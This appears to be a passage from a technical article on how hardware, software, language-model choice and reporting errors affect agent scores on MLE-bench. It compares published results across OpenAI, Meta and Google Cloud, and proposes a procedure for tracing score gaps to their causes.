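A second strategy is to use the reference solution's running time to correct for the difference between machines. This takes only a few hours of GPU time and lets the evaluator estimate what the agent would have scored on the standard machine. For example, if the reference script takes 1.3 times as long at a slower site, the evaluator could extend the time limit from 24 hours to 31.2. If each experiment takes 54 minutes of training and 6 minutes of model responses on the standard machine, the agent would complete 24 experiments there in 24 hours and 24.6 at the slower site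 in the extended time, which is close enough.

If each experiment takes 2 minutes of training and 6 minutes of language model responses, however, the same extension would allow 218 experiments instead of 180, because the language model isn't slower at that site. The right limit for this task would be 25.8 hours. A time correction therefore has to reflect how much of the work depends on the GPU, which differs between tasks and agents. Extra time also doesn't help when a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory.

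Correcting the score itself is riskier. If the reference solution scores 1 point lower at a site, adding 1 point to an agent's score assumes that the agent's code reacts to the environment in the same way. The reference solution also always performs the same training, so its score doesn't reflect how the environment changes the amount of training an agent can fit into a time budget. For quality and fixed-time scores, the reference solution is better for detecting environment effects than for correcting them.

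The third strategy spreads the runs over several environments to answer the broader question of how well the agent would do at a typical site. Nine runs over three sites use about as much GPU time as nine at one, but somebody has to set up and check each environment. The choice of sites also matters, because an average over three H100 clusters is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on an A10.

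Defence testers face a similar problem when equipment performs differently from day to day. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes statistical models that account for these daily differences and still allow conclusions about other days. Evaluators could treat sites the same way if they have enough sites to estimate the variation.

Testing agents on one standard machine is usually the most cost-effective way to rank them, and a smaller test on a second machine can show whether the ranking depends on the machine. To make claims about performance in general, an evaluator should add sites before repeats, unless the sites differ very little.

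### A reporting template

NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. The template below covers the environment and the remaining noise. Its entries continue the invented 20-contest evaluation and add a second language model, Y, which ran only on the A100.

| Item | Entry |
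|---|---|
| Suite and score | 20 MLE-bench contests, average percentile rank |
| Agents | One scaffold with language model X or Y, nine runs of every contest with each, alternating on all machines |
| GPU | One Nvidia A100 with 80 GB per attempt, one job per GPU, driver 580.95 |
| Software | Container image digest, PyTorch 2.9, cuDNN 9.10, TF32 for convolutions only, a new seed for every run, package list saved with each run |
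| Processors and main memory | 12 cores; 48 GB guaranteed, kill limit 144 GB (three times as much); three containers per host |
| Time limit | 24 hours without waits for refused model requests, 26 hours on the clock |
| Model access | Providers' public services; median response 41 seconds for X and 38 for Y; 1.2% and 1.5% of requests refused |
| Reference solution | Tolerance 60 to 64 minutes and accuracy 0.832 to 0.852; 23 of 24 checks passed; seven attempts repeated after the failed check |
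| Failures | Four of 360 attempts repeated after host failures; three kills at the memory limit counted as agent failures |
| Scores on the A100 | X 61.4, Y 53.6; standard error between runs 2.1 each, or 3.7 if sites vary by an assumed 3 points |
| Difference between models | 7.8 points, standard error 3.0, 95% interval 1.5 to 14.1 |
| Replay | X's final code from one pass, trained five times on each machine: 0.3 points higher on an H100, standard error 1.3 |
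| Second environment | X on an H100, nine runs: 66.1, which is 4.7 points higher, standard error 3.0 |
| Not tested | Y on the H100, GPUs with less than 80 GB |

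## When different organisations run the same suite

Few published scores come with a record as detailed as that template. A reader comparing results from two organisations usually has, for each, a score, the language model's name and a line or two about the machine.

### The entries on MLE-bench's leaderboard

MLE-bench's recommended setup is optional, and running times on the public leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours. The leaderboard has a column for the running time but none for the hardware, so anyone who wants to know which GPU an agent used has to look in the team's own paper. Chen and colleagues did this for several entries when they published their agent MARS. These are five of those entries, together with MARS+, their larger version:

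| Agent | Language model | GPU and time limit | Prepared knowledge | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | DeepSeek R1 | One A100, 12 hours | None | 29.3% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | One V100, 12 hours | None | 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One A800, 24 hours | Expert knowledge base | 43.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | One H100, up to 24 hours | Collected from several sources | 50.7% |
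| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | Two RTX 4090s, 24 hours | Lessons from 407 other Kaggle contests | 56.4% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | Two H100s, 24 hours | None | 62.7% |

A better GPU doesn't always come with a better score. R&D-Agent beat ML-Master by 6 points in the same 12 hours, although its V100 is a generation older than ML-Master's A100. The difference in language models is a more likely explanation. ML-Master 2.0, on two consumer graphics cards, also outscored Leeroo on an H100. The effect of the GPU can't be isolated from these six entries because they also differ in agent, language model, running time and prepared knowledge.

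Even the knowledge column is incomplete. MARS has no knowledge base, but it searches the web for suitable model designs before writing code.

Agents can also differ in their access to test scores. An agent on MLE-bench normally judges its programs by validation scores alone. According to Chen and colleagues, Leeroo stopped a run as soon as MLE-bench's grading software reported a medal. This rule prevents the agent from later replacing a medal-winning program with one that scores better only in validation.

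Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a related advantage in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They let their agents search with validation scores as usual but chose the final program by its test score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points on MLE-bench Lite, the suite's 22 easiest contests. Leeroo's rule differs, but the result suggests that access to test scores can matter as much as a large difference in hardware.

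Oddly, Leeroo made a valid submission, beat the median human and earned a medal in the same share of attempts, 50.7%. MARS, which used the same language model, made valid submissions in 98.7% of attempts and earned medals in 56.0%. Leeroo's team probably handed in only the runs that won medals, and the leaderboard counts missing attempts as failures. If so, Leeroo's medal rate is still meaningful, but its rate of valid submissions can't be compared with anyone else's.

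Comparing two versions of the same agent can be just as difficult. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents ML-Master 2.0 and credits its gains to a new way of storing and reusing experience. Its medal rate was 27 points higher than the original ML-Master's, but it also had a different language model, twice as much time and different GPUs. The new memory system may well have helped, but we can't tell by how much from the two leaderboard entries.

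### Different machines under the same description

Chen and colleagues write that they followed MLE-bench's standard protocol and ran each attempt on "a standard node". Their time limit matches the recommendation, but the node has a third of the recommended processors, half the recommended main memory, and an A100 with 40 GB of memory instead of an A10 with 24 GB.

Toledo and colleagues also say they adopt the benchmark's constraints, which they give as 24 hours and one GPU. Their GPU was an H200, which has almost six times the A10's memory and can do roughly eight times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second. But each agent had 24 processor cores instead of the recommended 36, and 100 GB of main memory instead of 440 GB. An agent that trains large neural networks would probably do better on this machine than on the recommended one, while one that loads a very large table into main memory might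 do worse.

Some agents also receive a description of their machine. Toledo and colleagues tell the language model in its prompts that it has one H200 and 24 CPUs, and ask it to suit its ideas to those resources. Someone who reruns this agent on an A10 without editing the prompts would get proposals for models that don't fit in memory. This would lower the score for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability or the GPU's speed.

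### Google Cloud's reruns of AIDE and AIRA-dojo

An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running the other teams' agents itself. Chen and colleagues, who work at Google Cloud, ran AIDE and AIRA-dojo on the same type of machine as MARS and with the same language models. AIRA-dojo is the software in which Toledo and colleagues run their agents, and other teams use the name for the agent as well. The medal rates on all 75 contests were:

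| Agent | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | With Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% |

On the public leaderboard, AIRA-dojo leads AIDE by 14.5 points (31.6% against 17.1%). In the reruns, it led by only 1.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro (standard error about 1.3) and 5.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro (standard error about 3.5). Most of the leaderboard gap therefore seems to come from something other than the agents' search methods. AIRA-dojo's leaderboard entry uses OpenAI's o3 on an H200, while AIDE's best entry uses the older o1-preview on an A10.

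The language model alone can account for a gap of that size. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised the three agents' medal rates by 9.3, 13.4 and 12.9 points. MARS gained more from the new model than from doubling the time limit twice.

The reruns make the comparison between agents fairer, but they can't show whether Google Cloud's machine gives higher or lower scores than anyone else's, because neither rerun used the language model of a leaderboard entry for the same agent. AIDE's results on the Lite contests illustrate the problem, since three organisations have run it there:

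| Organisation | GPU | Language model | Medal rate on Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A10 | GPT-4o | 18.6% |
| OpenAI | A10 | o1-preview | 35.2% |
| Meta | H200 | o1-preview | 45.9% |
| Meta | H200 | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% |
| Google Cloud | A100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.4% |
| Google Cloud | A100 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.0% |

The only model that two organisations tested is o1-preview. Google Cloud's best result and OpenAI's differ by almost 18 points, and there is no way to tell how much of that gap comes from the A100 and how much from the newer model.

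One agent's lead over another may vary less between sites than the agents' scores do. On Lite, AIRA-dojo's simplest agent led AIDE by 5.7 points at Meta with DeepSeek R1, and Google Cloud found leads of 4.5 and 3.1 points with its two models. The leads would be similar if the site shifted both agents' scores equally, but the standard errors of Google Cloud's two leads are about 5.2 and 6.3 points, so the similarity could be due to chance.

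Some rankings may also change. Toledo and colleagues tracked their agents' medal rates over the 24 hours. Two agents had clearly different rates after 3 hours, all of them had similar rates after 10, and meaningful differences reappeared only after 19. If a site's GPUs were half as fast, its 24-hour results might look more like Meta's at 12 hours, when the agents differed little.

### AIDE with o1-preview at OpenAI and Meta

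The two runs of AIDE with o1-preview come closest to a matched test of two sites:

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | o1-preview | o1-preview |
| Contests | 22 in MLE-bench Lite | The same 22 |
| Agent | AIDE | Meta's own implementation of AIDE |
| GPU | A10, 24 GB | H200, 141 GB |
| Processors | 36 | 24 |
| Main memory | 440 GB | 100 GB |
| Limit for the whole attempt | 24 hours | 24 hours |
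| Limit for one program | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| Medal rate | 35.2% | 45.9% |

Toledo and colleagues present the 10.7-point gap as a benefit of AIRA-dojo, their software environment. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's result has a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the standard error of Meta's result is about 1.5 points, as it was for Meta's later results on the same contests, the gap is almost four times its own standard error.

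The cause of the difference in scores is much less certain, because the GPU, the memory, the limit for each program, the installed software and the agent's code all changed together. Toledo and colleagues rewrote AIDE from its description and settings, and small differences in prompts or error handling can affect an agent throughout a run. They also found that the environment's reliability mattered. In early experiments, agents broke their own Python installations by adding packages, and external language model services slowed down as more runs went in parallel.

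At Meta, the medal rate on Lite with o3 later rose from 47.7% to 55.0% after Toledo and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort and improved the infrastructure. They made the file system faster, and they stored pretrained models locally because agents had been hitting rate limits when downloading them. A failed download can keep an agent from using a good pretrained model in a contest, so the local copies could plausibly have raised the medal rate. But so could the extra reasoning, and the published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

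Nobody can now repeat the original comparison exactly. OpenAI withdrew o1-preview after Meta's team had tested it in only one agent.

### Gaps that have nothing to do with hardware

Some scores differ even when the same organisation reports the same runs. Chan and colleagues give AIDE with o1-preview a medal rate of 16.9% on the full suite, while the leaderboard lists 17.1%. For the Lite contests alone, Toledo and colleagues quote OpenAI's result as 35.2% in one place and 34.3% in another, and the leaderboard lists 35.9%. Meta's advantage ranges from 10.0 to 11.6 points, depending on which of these Lite figures is used.

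The relative difference is larger for MLAB, an older scaffold that OpenAI tested with GPT-4o. Its medal rate is 0.8% in the MLE-bench paper and 1.6% on the leaderboard. Those rates amount to only 0.6 and 1.2 medals per complete pass through the 75 contests, or about two and four medals in total if each figure came from three passes. If ability had not really changed, six medals would still split at least that unevenly 69% of the time.

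Part of the MLAB gap may also be a reporting error. The leaderboard lists MLAB at 4.55% on the 22 easiest contests and zero on the other 53, which works out to 1.33% overall, not the listed 1.60%. For OpenAI's other baseline agents, the scores for the three difficulty groups combine to give the overall score almost exactly. The columns in the MLAB entry may come from different sets of runs. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the machine.

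Mislabelled models can cause larger errors. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare AIRA2 with AIRA-dojo on 30 MLE-bench contests. They report a 25.8% medal rate for AIRA-dojo with Gemini 3 Pro, but Toledo and colleagues report the same rate, with the same standard error, for AIRA-dojo with o3. The Gemini 3 Pro label is almost certainly a mistake. If so, AIRA2's lead over AIRA-dojo includes the benefit of a newer language model, as well as eight GPUs instead of one.

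OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, includes the same 30 contests. According to the figures Toledo and colleagues cite from it, OpenAI's agent had a medal rate of 6% with o3 and 8% with GPT-5, both without web browsing. Meta's agent reached 25.8% with o3, more than four times the rate of OpenAI's agent with the same model.

Hardware probably doesn't explain most of that gap. AIDE with the older o1-preview, which OpenAI had run on A10s, earned medals in 12.5% of attempts on these contests, about twice the 6% that the system card reports for the newer o3 in OpenAI's own agent. The scaffold therefore seems to matter a great deal, although reasoning settings and other details may also have differed. The 6% is a poor guide to what o3 could do in a better agent.

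Two organisations could rank agents differently from the same submissions if they chose different scores. After 24 hours, AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 is ahead of CobraAgent in percentile rank, but CobraAgent earned medals in more attempts (78.9% against 72.2%). AIRA2 won gold more often (41.1% against 16.7%).

Error margins can be just as hard to compare. In the same set of results, the standard error of the medal rate is 4.7 points for AIRA2 and 1.1 for CobraAgent, but this doesn't mean AIRA2 is four times as erratic. AIRA2's figure is what the usual formula gives for 90 independent attempts, so it includes differences in difficulty between contests. CobraAgent's is consistent with a calculation from the variation between three complete passes, which excludes those differences.

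### Tracing a gap to its cause

When two organisations get different scores, they should first confirm, before rerunning anything, that both used the same version of the language model, the same contests, the same agent code and the same scoring metric. They should also calculate the standard errors the same way and check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. These checks would have been enough to find the problems with AIRA-dojo's label and MLAB's overall score.

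Two organisations have run the same contests only if they used the same versions of them. MLE-bench's maintainers list known problems in 11 of the 75 contests but have put off fixing them until the second version of the suite, so that existing leaderboard scores stay valid. In four of the contests, the files given to the agent reveal some or all of the test answers. An agent that exploited all four could score up to 5.3 points higher on the full suite than it would on a repaired version.

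Next, the organisations exchange finished code, and each reruns the other's final programs as well as its own. If a program does equally well on both machines, the gap in scores comes from the process that produced it, such as the agent's code or how much work the agent could do in the time. If the program does worse on one machine, the cause is an outcome effect or a limit such as GPU memory.

Running the whole agent again is worthwhile only after that. The organisations start from one of the two setups and change one part of the environment at a time until it matches the other. Anthropic's tests of memory limits changed a single factor in this way.

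The gap between OpenAI's and Meta's results for AIDE is a good test of this procedure. At the first stage, the model's name, the contests and the scoring measure all match, and the gap is too large for chance, but the agent's code differs. To find out whether the code explains the gap, Meta would need to run OpenAI's version of AIDE inside AIRA-dojo. If the medal rate fell back towards 35%, the new implementation would be the main cause.

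For the second stage, OpenAI has published records of its o1-preview runs, which Toledo and colleagues used to calculate the score on 30 contests. If those records include the final programs, Meta could run them on an H200, and someone with an A10 could run Meta's programs. Programs that need more than 24 GB of GPU memory would fail on the A10, and counting the medals those programs had won would show how much of the gap depends on memory.

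The published evidence is mixed on whether GPU speed explains Meta's advantage. In the tests of longer time limits, each doubling of the limit raised an agent's medal rate by a relative 16% to 18% or so. At that rate, an effective speed-up of a little over threefold would explain the entire advantage, and an H200 is up to eight times as fast as an A10. But OpenAI's own test found that AIDE with GPT-4o did about as well without a GPU as with one. Toledo and colleagues also found that AIDE's medal rate stopped rising when they extended the search to 90 hours, so extra computing power seems to help it only up to a point.

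Meta's logs could help settle this without new runs. The H200 is at most eight times as fast as the A10, so three hours on it allow no more training than 24 hours on the A10, and far fewer calls to the language model. If AIDE had passed 35% at Meta after three hours, GPU speed can't be the whole explanation. If it was still well below 35%, speed remains a possible explanation.

The third stage needs a different language model because o1-preview is no longer available. DeepSeek R1 is a good choice because its weights are public and Meta has already run it in AIDE, with a medal rate of 39.8%. An evaluator would repeat that run on an A10, keeping Meta's software and other limits. Later runs would switch to OpenAI's limit for a single program, then to its processors and main memory, and finally to its software.

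The order of these changes can affect the answer. Toledo and colleagues cut the limit for one program from nine hours to four after preliminary experiments on H200s showed no loss of performance. A program that trains for three hours on an H200 could need most of a day on an A10, where either limit would stop it. One that takes 50 minutes on an H200 could need almost seven hours on an A10, which is within OpenAI's nine-hour limit but over Meta's four-hour limit. Testing the four-hour limit on both GPUs would reveal this interaction, but changing one factor at a time from a single starting point would miss it.

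These runs take a lot of compute. Meta's standard error of 1.5 points over 20 passes implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 points for one pass through the Lite contests. With three passes per setup, the difference between two setups has a standard error of 5.4 points, and an evaluator would detect a true gap of 10.7 points only about half the time. With 20 passes, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, but each setup then takes 10,560 GPU-hours. Most organisations would do better to stop after exchanging code unless the gap affects an important decision.

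Until someone does this work, the AIDE comparison suggests only that changing the site and implementation together can move a medal rate by about ten points. How much of that difference came from the H200 is unknown.

Organisations can make later comparisons much easier by running at least one agent that another organisation has already tested. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) came close to doing this. It reports that an agent called AIDE-human scored above six others on the 18 tasks of FML-bench, but the gaps between the leading agents could be explained by noise between runs. The benchmark's developers had evaluated the other six agents, which included the original AIDE. Running the original AIDE again alongside AIDE-human would have shown whether the same agent gets the same score at both sites. This would have taken 54 extra runs, with three repeats of each task.
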